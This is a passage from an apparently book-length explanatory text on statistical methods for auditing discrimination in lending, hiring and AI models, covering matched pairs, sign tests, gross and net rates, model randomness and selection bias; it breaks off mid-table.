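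A sign test can miss discrimination that runs in both directions, such as when one loan officer favours men and another favours women. For *All Other Things Being Equal* (2002), Turner, Freiberg and colleagues ran about 250 paired tests of mortgage lenders in Los Angeles and Chicago. On some measures, differences were frequent but favoured minority testers as often as white ones. Turner and colleagues warned that these differences could be random variation between loan officers' responses or could include real discrimination. Placebo pairs can help separate the two explanations, because two white testers would be treated differently just as often if chance explained all the differences.

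### Models that disagree with themselves

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so they can give two answers to the same prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often this happens with a clinical agent, a model that makes a series of decisions about a patient, from triage to prescription. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times without changes and compared each case's runs with one another. The main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, made a different decision in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7 per cent. If changing the patient's race altered 9 per cent of this model's decisions, that would not yet be evidence of bias.

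The rate varied from 2.2 per cent for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9 per cent for advising caution with controlled drugs. The researchers gave the model no criteria for the second decision, so some of the variation may come from a vague question. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted it, so an auditor has to measure it on the system being audited.

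Developers can reduce this randomness by setting a model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next word. This removed all disagreement between repeated answers in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. Answers from a model hosted by an outside company still differed in 2.3 per cent of comparisons. Taking the majority of five answers cut the main model's disagreement rate by 39 per cent, but an audit of majority answers doesn't test a system that gives each patient only one answer.

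Most of the variation comes from a few cases. The main model made the same choice all ten times for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 57,808 groups of matched résumés. Of the cases with unusually large gaps after a change of name, between 72 and 88 per cent also shifted a lot when only the random seed changed. Changing the name seems mostly to disturb scores that were already unstable.

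A conventional credit model gives the same applicant the same answer every time, but chance can still affect which model the bank gets. Training often starts from random numbers, and a slightly different set of past customers would also produce a different model. Two models that each judge 90 per cent of applicants correctly can disagree on as many as 20 per cent of them if they make mistakes on different people. These disagreements are most likely near the cut-off. An auditor with access to the training process can retrain the model several times and check whether women still fare worse than similar men. But if swapping the attribute changes the decision of the model in use, that model used the attribute, even if a retrained version would not.

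### Would any edit have changed the answer?

Rerunning an unchanged prompt isn't always enough of a check, because a language model may react to any change of wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 per cent of them. When they reworded one sentence without changing the gender, it changed its answer to 14.1 per cent.

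They also re-examined a study of how two Llama models advised patients. It had tested four kinds of edit on three questions, giving 24 combinations across the two models. In 14 of these, the edit changed the model's output by more than run-to-run variation could explain. In 12 of those 14, however, the effect was not clearly larger than that of harmless rewording. The rewording has to be about as extensive as the edit under test. On one question, rewording 5 per cent of the text changed 6 per cent of the answers, and rewording 60 per cent changed 14 per cent.

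This comparison could be too strict to detect real bias, so the researchers tested it on a known effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The smaller Llama model changed its answer 87 per cent of the time, far more often than it did after rewording.

A subtler bias appeared when the model Qwen3-32B had to name each person's profession from biographies of professors and nurses. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. But changing a man to a woman consistently moved the model's score towards "nurse". The shift was about half a unit on a scale where scores typically varied by 15 to 20, so it rarely changed the answer. The bias was clear from the consistent direction of the shift, though it barely affected the number of changed answers.

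The figures of 14.9 and 14.1 per cent therefore don't show that gender has no effect on DeepSeek-R1. Yang and colleagues read such results as a failure to distinguish the effect of changing gender from the effect of rewording. They also point out that a paraphrase can accidentally change a sentence's meaning, which would inflate the effect of rewording and make a real gender effect harder to detect.

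### A fact the auditor did not match on

A gap too large to be explained by chance may still come from something the auditor didn't record. This happened even in an experiment, when a scheduling flaw led Vohra and Ravikiran to put Black names on weaker applications.

With real applicants, the best check is to read their application files. *Anatomy of a Fair-Lending Exam* (Calem and Longhofer, 2000) describes how Federal Reserve examiners did this at a large mortgage lender. They first used the data that lenders must report under federal law to match each minority application to white applications for the same type of loan, in the same market and quarter, with similar incomes and loan amounts. The lender had refused 16.9 per cent of the minority applicants and 11.3 per cent of their white matches. For conventional home-purchase loans in one metropolitan area, the figures were 17.3 and 8.4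 per cent.

The examiners selected 420 files for those loans and dropped 80, mostly because they belonged to a special programme with different rules. The lender had refused 43 of the remaining 340 applications, including 30 of the 154 from minority applicants. The refusal rates were 19.5 per cent for minority applicants and 7.0 per cent for white applicants.

The examiners collected 72 items of information from each file, such as debts, savings and credit history. Economists used these in a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. A white applicant with an average income and none of the special features in the model had a 2.62 per cent chance of refusal. Minority status added 4.72 percentage points, which made refusal 2.8 times as likely. (The paper's text gives 4.56 points, which is the figure for another factor.) The gap was wider for riskier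 loans. Among otherwise similar applicants seeking to borrow more than 80 per cent of the home's value, the model predicted approval for 92.81 per cent of white and 81.45 per cent of minority applicants. Chance alone would produce an effect of this size less than 2 per cent of the time.

The examiners then read all 43 refused files and compared them with approved ones that looked no stronger in the regression. In 20 cases, the lender had refused the loan mainly because the application was incomplete or because it couldn't verify something, such as the applicant's income. When the economists excluded these cases and all applications that came through brokers, minority applicants still fared significantly worse.

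Most of the other refused files also contained reasons for refusal that the regression had left out. The most common was a debt that a collector was still pursuing. The examiners had recorded whether applicants had ever had a debt in collection, but not whether they had paid it. Some reasons were too unusual to include in any regression, such as a flat in a building with many vacancies. Only two files contained nothing new, and the regression had already given those applicants a very low chance of approval. Among applicants with unpaid debts, the examiners found no case where the lender had treated comparable minority and white applicants differently. They concluded that there was no evidence of illegal discrimination.

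### Reasons found afterwards

A reviewer who looks for a reason to refuse a loan can nearly always find one. Suppose half of mortgage files contain some flaw, whether or not the lender approved the loan. A reviewer who read only the 43 refused files would find flaws in about 21 of them even if the lender had refused applicants at random. A flaw explains a refusal only if the lender usually refuses other people who have it. The reviewer therefore has to look for the same flaw in approved files, preferably without knowing anyone's race or the lender's decision.

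The examiners compared refused files with approved ones, but Calem and Longhofer don't report how many approved applicants had unpaid debts. Their list of refusals mentions such debts in six files, five of them from minority applicants. Apart from these and the 20 cases of missing or unverifiable information, 17 refusals remain, 11 of which involved minority applicants. The conclusion about these 17 depends on the examiners' judgment of a mixture of problems. That judgment may well be correct, but it is weaker evidence than a count of the same problems in both approved and refused files.

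An auditor who can't see the files can at least calculate how influential a missing fact would have to be to explain the gap. In the simplest case, the gap a fact creates is its effect on the chance of refusal multiplied by the difference in how common it is in the two groups. The raw gap in this examination was 12.5 percentage points. A fact that raised the chance of refusal by 50 points would have to be 25 points more common among minority applicants to explain all of it.

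A file may also be incomplete because of how the lender handled it. Of the 20 refusals for missing or unverifiable information, 14 were of minority applicants. These refusals affected 9 per cent of the minority applicants in the sample and 3 per cent of the white applicants, a difference that remained statistically significant in a separate regression. Calem and Longhofer accept that a lender could cause such a gap by making less effort to verify minority applicants' incomes and savings, but the examiners found no sign that staff had spent less time on those applicants' files.

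The mortgage tests by Turner and colleagues suggest how unequal treatment could affect a loan file before anyone applies. The researchers gave each minority tester slightly better finances than the white partner, and both asked lenders how much they could borrow. Lenders in Los Angeles and Chicago coached Black testers less than white ones, and in Chicago they also followed up less. One loan officer in the Los Angeles area gave a white tester a complete application package and estimated that she could borrow $332,500. The officer gave her Black partner no package and an estimate of $237,500. If the partner had applied, she might have submitted a weaker file, and a later reader would have seen the missing documents but not the unequal treatment.

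### Unequal spread

Heckman and Siegelman (1993) argued that a hiring experiment can mislead even if the two groups have the same average on every characteristic, including those employers can't see. Heckman concluded in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998) that audits can find discrimination where there is none and hide it where it exists.

Suppose an employer cares about the qualifications on a résumé plus a hidden quality such as motivation, and wants the total to reach a certain bar. If hidden quality follows a normal curve, an applicant's chance of an interview is

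Φ( (*q* − *g*) / *s* ),

where *q* is how far the résumé alone puts the applicant above the bar, *g* is any amount the employer deducts because of race, and *s* is the standard deviation of hidden quality in the applicant's group. Φ converts the result into a probability. Now let *s* be 1.5 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants, with the same average for both and no deduction for anyone.

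| Résumé | White applicants interviewed | Black applicants interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below the bar | 25% | 16% |
| At the bar | 50% | 50% |
| One unit above the bar | 75% | 84% |

Suppose hidden quality varies more among white applicants than among Black applicants. A larger share of white applicants will then have hidden quality high enough to make up for a weak résumé, and a larger share will have hidden quality low enough to outweigh a strong one. A researcher who sends out only weak résumés will therefore find apparent discrimination against Black applicants, and one who sends out only strong résumés will find it against white applicants.

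Unequal spread can also hide discrimination. If the employer deducts a third of a unit from every Black applicant, 75 per cent of the applicants with strong résumés get interviews in each group.

Fictitious applicants have no hidden quality, so in an experiment using written applications the employer must be acting on a belief about how much hidden quality varies within a group. Neumark's 2012 paper, *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, treats this separately from discrimination. US law forbids employers to make assumptions about a group's average, but Neumark knows of no legal writing that applies the same rule to assumptions about variation within the group. Neumark also thinks the effect comes largely from giving all the invented applicants similar qualifications, and so wouldn't carry over to real applicants, who vary much more. Someone who lost an interview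 this way could still object that the same application under a different name would have got one. The critique concerns why the employer responded to the names, not whether the names caused the gap.

### Neumark's correction

The correction requires résumés of varying quality. In the example of hidden discrimination, suppose the researcher also sends résumés exactly at the bar.

| Résumé | White applicants interviewed | Black applicants interviewed |
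|---|---|---|
| At the bar | 50% | 37% |
| One unit above the bar | 75% | 75% |

On a normal curve, the rise from 50 to 75 per cent for white applicants is 0.67 standard deviations, and the rise from 37 to 75 per cent for Black applicants is 1. The same improvement in the résumé produced both rises, so the standard deviation must be 1.5 times as large for white applicants. The 37 per cent success rate also means that Black applicants with résumés at the bar fall, on average, 0.33 standard deviations short of it. Their standard deviation is 1 unit, so the shortfall is a third of a unit, which is the amount the employer deducted.

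Neumark applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for African-American-sounding names. The weaker response suggests that employers expected Black applicants to vary more in qualities the résumés didn't show. Since most résumés received no callback, this greater variation would have helped Black applicants and concealed part of the discrimination. The uncorrected gap was 3.0 percentage points after allowing for the contents of the résumés. In his main estimates, Neumark attributed between 5.4 and 8.6 points to discrimination. However, the difference in variation wasn't statistically significant, and the margins of error on the corrected estimates were about six times as wide as those on the original ones.

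The method assumes that employers value a qualification equally on a Black and a white applicant's résumé. If some employers value a diploma less when the applicant is Black, as Kohler-Hausmann suggests, the diploma will help that applicant less even when the spreads are equal. The correction would then misattribute a form of discrimination to a difference in spread. Neumark checks for this by comparing several qualifications, because unequal spread should weaken the effect of each in the same proportion. The résumé data passed this test, but they would also have passed if employers had discounted all of Black applicants' qualifications by the same proportion.

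In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), Neumark and Rich applied the correction to ten experiments that had varied applicants' qualifications and found discrimination, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's. The results of the four housing experiments held up. In the labour-market experiments, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. The changes of sign seriously challenge the original findings, but a loss of significance alone is a weaker challenge because the correction can greatly widen the margin of error.

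Unequal spread can also affect an audit of past loans if loan officers knew things that the records omit, and those things vary more among one sex than the other. One warning sign is a gap that favours men among weak applicants and women among strong ones.

### Matching on the result of discrimination

If an auditor matches on everything in the file to avoid missing a relevant fact, the audit can hide discrimination, because some of the entries may result from it. The deputies' notes on drivers' behaviour in the Alamance County case, for example, may have resulted from discrimination.

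Suppose 100 women and 100 men with equal finances apply for loans. Loan officers call the men about missing payslips but don't call the women, and 30 women's files and 10 men's files stay incomplete. The bank refuses every incomplete application and approves the rest, so it refuses three times as many women as men. An auditor who matches on completeness will compare women and men who both have incomplete files. The bank refused all of them, so the audit finds no discordant pairs.

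If the auditor doesn't match on completeness, the 20-point gap returns. But if the officers had called everyone and more of the women had ignored the call, it would be unfair to blame the bank for that gap. The auditor therefore needs to know how each entry came about. A pay audit that matches employees on job grade has the same problem if the employer promotes women more slowly than men.

One solution is to audit the doubtful entry as a separate decision. For example, the auditor can check whether loan officers ask similar women and men for missing documents equally often. If they don't, the auditor shouldn't match applicants on whether their files are complete. If the records don't show what officers asked each applicant for, the auditor can report the gap both with and without that match. A gap that appears only without the match is a reason to investigate how the bank assembles its files.

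## What do pairs show that group averages hide?

Equal approval rates for women and men can hide very different treatment of individuals. Suppose an auditor matches 100 women with 100 similar men at each of three banks, all of which approve 60 per cent of each group:

| Outcome for the pair | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approved | 60 | 45 | 20 |
| Only the man approved | 0 | 15 | 40 |
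| Only the woman approved | 0 | 15 | 40 |
| Both refused | 40 | 25 | 0 |

Approval rates alone can't distinguish the three banks. Bank A treats every pair alike, while Bank C treats 80 of the 100 pairs differently, which could happen if it preferred men for business loans and women for home loans.

A group can also do worse overall while some of its members do better than their matches. Suppose another bank, tested with 100 pairs, approves both people in 45, only the man in 15 and only the woman in 5. It approves 60 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women. A defender of the bank could truthfully cite the five pairs in which it preferred the woman, but women still fared worse overall.

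### Gross and net rates

Researchers summarise such results in two ways. The *gross rate* is the share of all pairs in which the majority member got better treatment. The *net rate* is that share minus the share in which the minority member got better treatment. In the last example, counting men as the majority, the gross rate is 15 per cent and the net rate is 10 per cent. Some economists use "gross" for the sum of the two shares, which here would be 20 per cent, so it helps to check which definition a study uses.

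For yes-or-no decisions, the net rate is the difference between the two groups' approval rates. The men's rate is the share of pairs where both people were approved plus the share where only the man was. The women's rate is the share where both were approved plus the share where only the woman was. Subtracting the women's rate from the men's cancels the pairs where both were approved and leaves the net rate. Pairing can make this figure more precise, but the only new information it adds is the number of discordant pairs.

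Gross and net rates can give very different impressions. Oh and Yinger report that in the 2012 US housing study, agents treated the White renter better than the Black renter in 28.4 per cent of tests (the gross rate) and the Black renter better in 19.6 per cent, so the net rate was about 9 per cent. For homebuyers, the figures were 40.7 and 30.9 per cent, so the net rate was about 10 per cent. With 1,881 rental tests and 1,118 sales tests, chance is very unlikely to explain either net rate.

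Researchers have long disagreed about which rate measures discrimination. The National Academies' *Developing a Model of Housing Discrimination* describes a workshop where the housing study's designers discussed an ideal experiment, in which perfectly matched testers meet identical circumstances. They thought the gross rate would be the right measure in that experiment, because race would be the only reason for any difference. They accepted that nobody can run such an experiment. A flat may be let between two visits, or the testers may meet different agents. The economist Joseph Altonji pointed out that the gross rate will therefore be above zero even if every agent ignores race.

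The net rate is meant to remove these accidents. If the testers visit in random order, a flat is as likely to be taken before the White tester's visit as before the Black tester's, so the two kinds of case should cancel out. But the subtraction also removes cases in which an agent deliberately favoured the minority tester. Suppose agents steer Black customers away from White neighbourhoods in 20 per cent of tests and White customers away from Black neighbourhoods in 10 per cent. The net rate would be 10 per cent, although agents discriminated against Black customers in 20 per cent of tests. The National Academies' *Defining Housing Discrimination* therefore describes the gross rate as an overestimate and the net rate as an underestimate.

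That isn't always true of the net rate, as Altonji also noted. If the White testers happened to differ from the Black testers in some way that agents may legitimately consider, such as how interested they seemed in the flat, the net rate would count the effect of that difference as discrimination.

Pitingolo and Ross (2015), in *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012*, defend the net rate but call the evidence mixed. In sales tests, the gross rate for the number of homes offered or inspected is often 30 to 40 percentage points higher than the net rate. They argue that steering is far too rare to explain that gap, so most of it is probably chance. They also cite HUD's placebo pairs, which showed no sign that the net rate was too low, but these pairs are weak support because they came from only two cities.

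Another approach is to model the agents' behaviour and estimate how much of it is systematic. *How common is housing discrimination?* (2000) used this approach to calculate lower and upper limits on the incidence of discrimination. The lower limit was often well above the simple net rate, and the upper limit was close to the gross rate or sometimes above it. The net rate is still the safer measure of how much worse one group fares. But a low net rate is poor evidence that few people suffered discrimination, since either Bank A or Bank C could produce it.

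### Thirty-four banks, four callers

A small study by the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, a US group that campaigns for fair lending, shows how much the findings depend on the pairs with the opposite result. For *Does Perceived Socio-Economic Status Impact Access to Credit* (Lederer, Oros and colleagues, 2021), four men telephoned each of 34 bank branches in the Washington area to ask about small-business loans. One White and one Black caller sounded highly educated, while the other White caller and the other Black caller sounded less educated.

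The researchers chose the callers by playing recordings of their voices to a panel, and gave the callers scripts of different reading difficulty. The difference they call "socio-economic status" was in perceived education, not income. The callers who sounded less educated had slightly better finances on paper, as did the Black callers compared with the White ones.

Two fair-lending experts then read the callers' accounts and found that the bank had treated the White caller better in 13 of the 34 tests (38.2 per cent) with educated-sounding callers, and in 15 of the 34 (44.1 per cent) with the others. These gross rates look similar, but to interpret them we also need to know how often the bank treated the Black caller better. Suppose it did so in nine of the tests with educated-sounding callers and four of the others.

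| | Sounded more educated | Sounded less educated |
|---|---|---|
| White caller favoured | 13 | 15 |
| Black caller favoured (supposed) | 9 | 4 |
| No difference | 12 | 15 |
| Gross rate | 38% | 44% |
| Net rate | 12% | 32% |
| Two-sided sign test | *p* = 0.52 | *p* = 0.02 |

The sign test treats each discordant pair as a coin toss and ignores the other pairs. Twenty-two tosses split 13 to 9 or more unevenly about 52 per cent of the time, so the result in the first column would be unremarkable. Nineteen split 15 to 4 or more unevenly only 2 per cent of the time.

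If five tests had favoured the Black caller instead of four, *p* for the second result would be 0.04, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. With six, it would be 0.08. In the first column, *p* would be only just below 0.05 with four such tests.

A *p* of 0.52 would not show that banks treated the educated-sounding callers equally. Twenty-two discordant pairs have to split at least 17 to 5 to reach the usual threshold for significance, so a study of this size can miss a fairly large bias. The table also wouldn't show that sounding educated protects Black customers, because chance could easily explain the difference between a 13–9 split and a 15–4 split.

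The test also depends on someone deciding who was treated better, which isn't always obvious. One bank emailed the educated-sounding White caller a list of 11 things to submit with an application. It sent the educated-sounding Black caller seven, the other White caller nine and the other Black caller no email. Lederer and colleagues count the shorter list as worse treatment, because an incomplete application takes longer to process. Another reviewer might see the longer list as a greater burden and score that pair the opposite way in the sign test.

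On average across all the calls, banks told the educated-sounding Black callers about loan fees significantly more often than their White counterparts, but told the White callers more often about personal guarantees. Banks showed no significant racial difference in how often they encouraged equally educated-sounding callers to apply. A bank that checked only whether its staff encouraged customers to apply would therefore have found no significant racial disparity, even if individual callers received very different help.

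### Models that look fair by group

*FlipTest*, which pairs two whole groups by optimal transport, examines a hiring model that passes a group test. The invented example comes from earlier work by Lipton and colleagues. Applicants have only two features, work experience and hair length, and women tend to have longer hair. The model was trained to hire men and women at similar rates, and it hired 27 per cent of 10,000 men and 30 per cent of 10,000 women.

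When the researchers paired each woman with a male counterpart, the model rejected 715 women whose counterparts it hired, and hired 1,215 women whose counterparts it rejected. These are about 7 and 12 per cent of the women. Errors in the mapping alone had changed the decision for only about 3 per cent in each direction.

With exact one-to-one pairs, the two parts of the flipset are the same size if and only if the two groups have equal approval rates. *FlipTest* proves this, and it follows from the same subtraction as the net rate. Here the two parts differ by 500 women, or 5 percentage points, while the hiring rates differ by 3 points. The two gaps differ because the counterparts are computer-generated, and the model hired about 25 per cent of them, compared with 27 per cent of the real men.

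The features of the women in the flipset show that the model equalised the hiring rates by rewarding long hair. The 1,215 advantaged women had slightly less experience than their male counterparts but hair 1.6 standard deviations longer. The 715 disadvantaged women had 1.3 standard deviations less experience than their male counterparts. They had more experience than the average woman but shorter hair. Under the model's weights, an applicant needed about 1.2 standard deviations more experience to make up for hair that was one standard deviation shorter.

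Short-haired men and women who lost jobs to less experienced applicants with long hair therefore have the best grounds for complaint. Black and colleagues conclude that the model discriminates against some men. Many of the 715 women may have no complaint about their own pairs, because their counterparts were more experienced.

A flip can also come from the way the method forms pairs. In the researchers' deliberately biased police model, narcotics arrests counted heavily towards a high-risk label. They tested the model separately on people the original police scores had rated low risk and high risk. Among the low-risk people, it flagged 499 Black people whose white counterparts it didn't flag, with no flips in the other direction. Among the high-risk people, 216 flips went against Black people and 102 went in their favour.

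Those 102 cases probably reflect age differences rather than favouritism. The high-risk group included few white people, most of them young, while the Black people's ages varied more. Matching the two groups as a whole therefore paired some older Black people with much younger white people, and the model rates younger people as higher risk.

In another audit, pairs made with and without a causal model gave similar results. The researchers tested a model that used race as an input to predict whether law students would finish in the top half of their class. They compared Black students with white counterparts generated first by optimal transport and then by a causal model. The flipsets, meaning the people whose prediction differed from their counterpart's, contained 835 people with optimal transport and 811 with the causal model. In every one of these pairs, the Black student received the worse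 prediction.

Auditors can also look for hidden disparities in subgroups without forming pairs. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2019), in *Multi-Differential Fairness Auditor for Black Box Classifiers*, reweight the records so that two groups have the same mix of relevant features, then train a second model to find subgroups in which group membership is correlated with the decision. If race still helps predict the decision within a subgroup, the classifier treats similar people in that subgroup differently.

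One study searched for the subgroup treated worst by a tool that predicts violent reoffending in Broward County, Florida. Among people with little criminal history, the tool was three times as likely to give a high-risk rating to African-Americans as to similar people of other races. In three other data sets, classifiers adjusted to equalise group averages still disadvantaged members of smaller subgroups. Because the method searches for the worst-treated subgroup, chance may exaggerate some of these gaps.

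### Scores that move in no consistent direction

The hair-length model at least followed a rule that an auditor could discover. *Bias in the Tails*, an April 2026 study of résumé summaries, found that changing the applicant's name sometimes raised the score and sometimes lowered it, with no group consistently ahead. The study calls this *symmetric instability*.

Researchers built 1,073 invented résumés from standard US job descriptions, matched them to real advertisements and gave each résumé eight names, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. Four language models wrote nearly a million summaries, each with three factual sentences and a fourth about how well the applicant suited the job. The factual sentences hardly changed with the name, but the fourth sometimes did. In one case, Llama's summary described an applicant for a chief executive's job as able to direct staff when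 the name suggested an Asian woman, but listed staff management and fiscal accountability as the same applicant's strengths when the name suggested a Black man.

The researchers then had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The models read either the résumé, the fourth sentence alone or the whole summary. This table gives the results for summaries that Gemma wrote:

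| What the rating model read | Scores for the eight names differed by 2 points or more (GPT-4o-mini / Gemma) | Pairs of names on opposite sides of a pass mark of 6 (GPT-4o-mini / Gemma) |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.4% / 8.1% | 5.6% / 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence alone | 14.0% / 20.6% | 8.8% / 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 5.9% / 8.3% | 4.4% / 4.4% |

When the models read the résumés, some groups consistently scored higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence, GPT-4o-mini's ratings showed no significant difference between groups and Gemma's differences were negligible, but the scores for a single applicant varied much more. This is probably because the summaries almost never included the name, so the rating model could react only to wording, which varied but didn't consistently favour any group. An audit that compared only group averages would have passed this system despite the larger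 variation in individual applicants' scores.

With the whole summary, the variation mostly fell back to the level of the résumés, except in the tenth of cases where the fourth sentence had varied most. In those cases, 15.2 per cent of applicants had scores at least 2 points apart, compared with 7.2 per cent when the models read the résumés.

The names didn't cause all of this variation, since most of the unstable cases also shifted when only the random seed changed. Still, two names suggesting different races usually produced large changes more often than names suggesting the same race, and differences in name length had no effect. This suggests that race had some influence.

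### Are arbitrary differences discrimination?

*Bias in the Tails* treats these differences as a harm even though no group loses overall. It argues that a system violates counterfactual fairness if changing only the name changes the score. It also cites Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that arbitrary exclusion can be harmful when it is systematic, whichever group it affects.

Whether a change in score is also discrimination depends on what caused it. Suppose a model approves Anna on one run and refuses her on the next, and its approval rate is the same when her file lists her as a man. She can fairly complain that chance decided her loan, but not that her sex did. A man with an otherwise identical file would have had the same chance of approval, which satisfies Dwork and colleagues' condition.

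Now suppose the model favours men who want to start building firms and women who want to open nurseries. The two preferences may cancel out in the approval rates, but the model still refuses some women loans for building firms because they are women, and lending to other women for nurseries doesn't make up for that. It would be a mistake to call the model fair because the approval rates balance, since it discriminates against individual men and women.

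A model might also react to one particular name, as gemma3 seemed to do with Greg Baker in the pain study. Race would not be the cause, but the harm could still be serious if many employers used the same model, because they might all reject the same applicant for the same trivial reason.

An auditor can sometimes tell these cases apart by looking for something that predicts who is favoured. Suppose 100 pairs include 20 that favour the man and 20 that favour the woman. If the building-firm pairs split 15 to 5 in favour of men and the nursery pairs split 15 to 5 in favour of women, a sign test gives *p* = 0.04 for each. The auditor should choose this division before seeing the results, because with enough ways of dividing the pairs, some will look lopsided by chance. When testing a model, the auditor can also repeat the same swap many times. If the male version of one application nearly always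 does better, the difference isn't due to random variation between runs, although a single pair of names can't show that sex is the reason.

### What nobody can know about one person

Suppose the bank approves 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women, and the two groups are alike in every recorded fact. It might seem to follow that sex decided the outcome for 10 per cent of applicants. That is only the smallest possible figure. Each applicant falls into one of four types, and both of these divisions produce the same approval rates:

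| How the bank would decide | Fewest affected | Most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the person as a man or a woman | 50% | 10% |
| Approve only as a man | 10% | 50% |
| Approve only as a woman | 0% | 40% |
| Refuse either way | 40% | 0% |

Write *p*₁ for the approval rate for men and *p*₂ for the approval rate for women. The share of people whom the bank would approve only as men lies between

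max(*p*₁ − *p*₂, 0) and min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₂).

The upper limit holds because these people must be among both the 60 per cent approved as men and the 50 per cent refused as women. Statisticians call the two limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) discusses them for the share of people whom a treatment harms. The problem is the same there, because nobody can both receive a treatment and go without it.

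The range is even wider for someone the bank has refused. The bank refuses half of all women. If 10 per cent of all applicants would get the loan only as men, one in five of the refused women would have got it as men. If the share is 50 per cent, all of them would have. So for a woman like Anna, about whom the auditor knows only the recorded facts and the refusal, the chance that she would have got the loan as a man is anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent.

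Random assignment doesn't narrow this range. An auditor who assigns men's and women's names to applications at random measures the two approval rates accurately, but each application still goes out under only one name. A larger sample doesn't narrow the range either, because it only makes the estimates of the two rates more precise.

When the two people in each pair are alike only in the recorded facts, an auditor can't tell from the pairs what share of individuals would have had a different outcome if their sex had been different. If a bank approves 60 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women, and other influences on the two decisions are unrelated, it will approve only the man in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent of pairs (the gross rate) and only the woman in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent. The auditor would see these figures whether sex decided the outcome for the fewest or the most people that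 those approval rates allow.

More information about the applicants can help. Suppose half of them have steady jobs and half don't, and compare two banks with the same overall rates:

| | Steady job: men / women approved | No steady job: men / women approved | Share approved only as men |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 100% / 90% | 20% / 10% | 10–15% |
| Second bank | 90% / 40% | 30% / 60% | 25–45% |

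The auditor calculates the limits separately for people with and without steady jobs, then averages them. For the first bank, the upper limit falls from 50 to 15 per cent. For the second bank, the lower limit rises from 10 to 25 per cent, because the overall rates hid a preference for men among people with steady jobs and for women among the rest. *What's the Harm?* (2022) proves that this procedure gives the narrowest range the data can support. The range shrinks to a single figure only in extreme cases, such as when the bank approves every man of a certain type.

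### Running the same case twice

An auditor doesn't need these limits when a fixed model takes sex as an input and always gives the same answer to the same application. Swapping the recorded sex reveals both answers for each person. If the auditor runs 1,000 applications both ways, and the model approves 130 only as men and 30 only as women, those are the actual numbers, and the auditor can identify the people in each group. The result covers only the model's use of the recorded sex.

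If a language model's answers vary from run to run, an auditor can still estimate one person's chances by running the same application many times. Suppose the model approves Anna in 50 per cent of 1,000 runs that list her as a woman and 60 per cent of 1,000 runs that list her as a man. Being listed as a woman then lowers her chance of approval by about 10 percentage points. The auditor learns much more about Anna this way than from a group of similar applicants, because every run uses her own file, but still can't tell whether the particular run that refused her would have approved her as a man.

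Neither test is possible for a loan officer's past decision, because the officer decided Anna's case only once and can't judge it afresh. Other applicants' files can show how the officer tends to treat women like her, and better records can narrow the range, but rarely to a single number.

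## What goes wrong when only rejected or flagged people are audited?

People rarely complain about a loan they got, so a regulator who investigates complaints starts with refusals. File reviews often start there too, because a refusal is the decision a lender has to justify. The Federal Reserve's examiners, for example, read every refused file in their mortgage sample and used approved files for comparison. Some algorithms also start with refusals. The score that Lenders and Calders proposed exists only for women whom the bank refused.

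In each case, the auditor selects people based on the decision being audited, which can make a fair bank look biased or a biased bank look fair.

### Fifty pairs at a fair bank

Suppose an auditor forms 50 random pairs, each with a minority applicant and a White applicant whose finances are similar. The bank decides each application independently, and every applicant has an 80 per cent chance of approval, regardless of group. It will refuse about 10 of the 50 minority applicants, and about 8 of those 10 will have a White partner who was approved. A journalist could interview these eight people and truthfully report that the bank refused each of them but lent to a White customer with similar finances.

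The bank also refuses about 10 of the White applicants, and about 8 of those are matched with a minority applicant who was approved. An auditor who starts from refused minority applicants never sees these pairs. A sign test doesn't correct for this. It gives *p* = 0.008 for eight pairs that all favor the White applicant, but the auditor's way of choosing pairs made it impossible for any pair to favor the minority applicant.

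The figure of 8 in 10 looks like a measure of discrimination, but it is only the approval rate for White applicants. It stays the same if the bank really does discriminate, and approves only 60 per cent of minority applicants:

| | Fair bank | Biased bank |
|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants refused | 10 | 20 |
| Of these, White partner approved | 8 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| White applicant refused, minority partner approved | 8 | 6 |

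Auditing only refused applicants would make the most lenient bank look the most discriminatory. If a bank approved 95 per cent of applicants of every race, 95 per cent of the minority applicants it refused would be matched with a White applicant who was approved.

To correct for this, the auditor also starts from refused White applicants and looks for similar minority applicants who were approved. The features, the distance limit and the effort spent reading files must be the same in both directions. At the fair bank, the auditor then finds 8 pairs in each direction. At the biased bank, there are 16 pairs in which the minority applicant was refused and 6 in which the White applicant was. Even that difference just misses the usual threshold for significance, so the auditor would want more than 50 pairs.

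The same error can enter a nearest-neighbour search if the auditor counts the complainant's own refusal. Suppose a bank refuses 20 per cent of applicants regardless of gender, and the auditor finds 15 women and 15 men like Anna. On average, the bank will have refused three of the women and three of the men. Adding Anna raises the women's refusals to 4 out of 16, or 25 per cent, against 20 per cent for the men, so a gap of 5 points appears even though the bank treats everyone alike. Ordinary situation testing leaves her out, which removes this error but not the next one.

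### A bank that is unfair in both directions

Suppose 1,000 women apply to another bank, half for car loans and half for home repair loans. The bank is stricter with women who want car loans and with men who want home repair loans.

| | Car loans | Home repairs | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's refusal rate | 40% | 20% | 30% |
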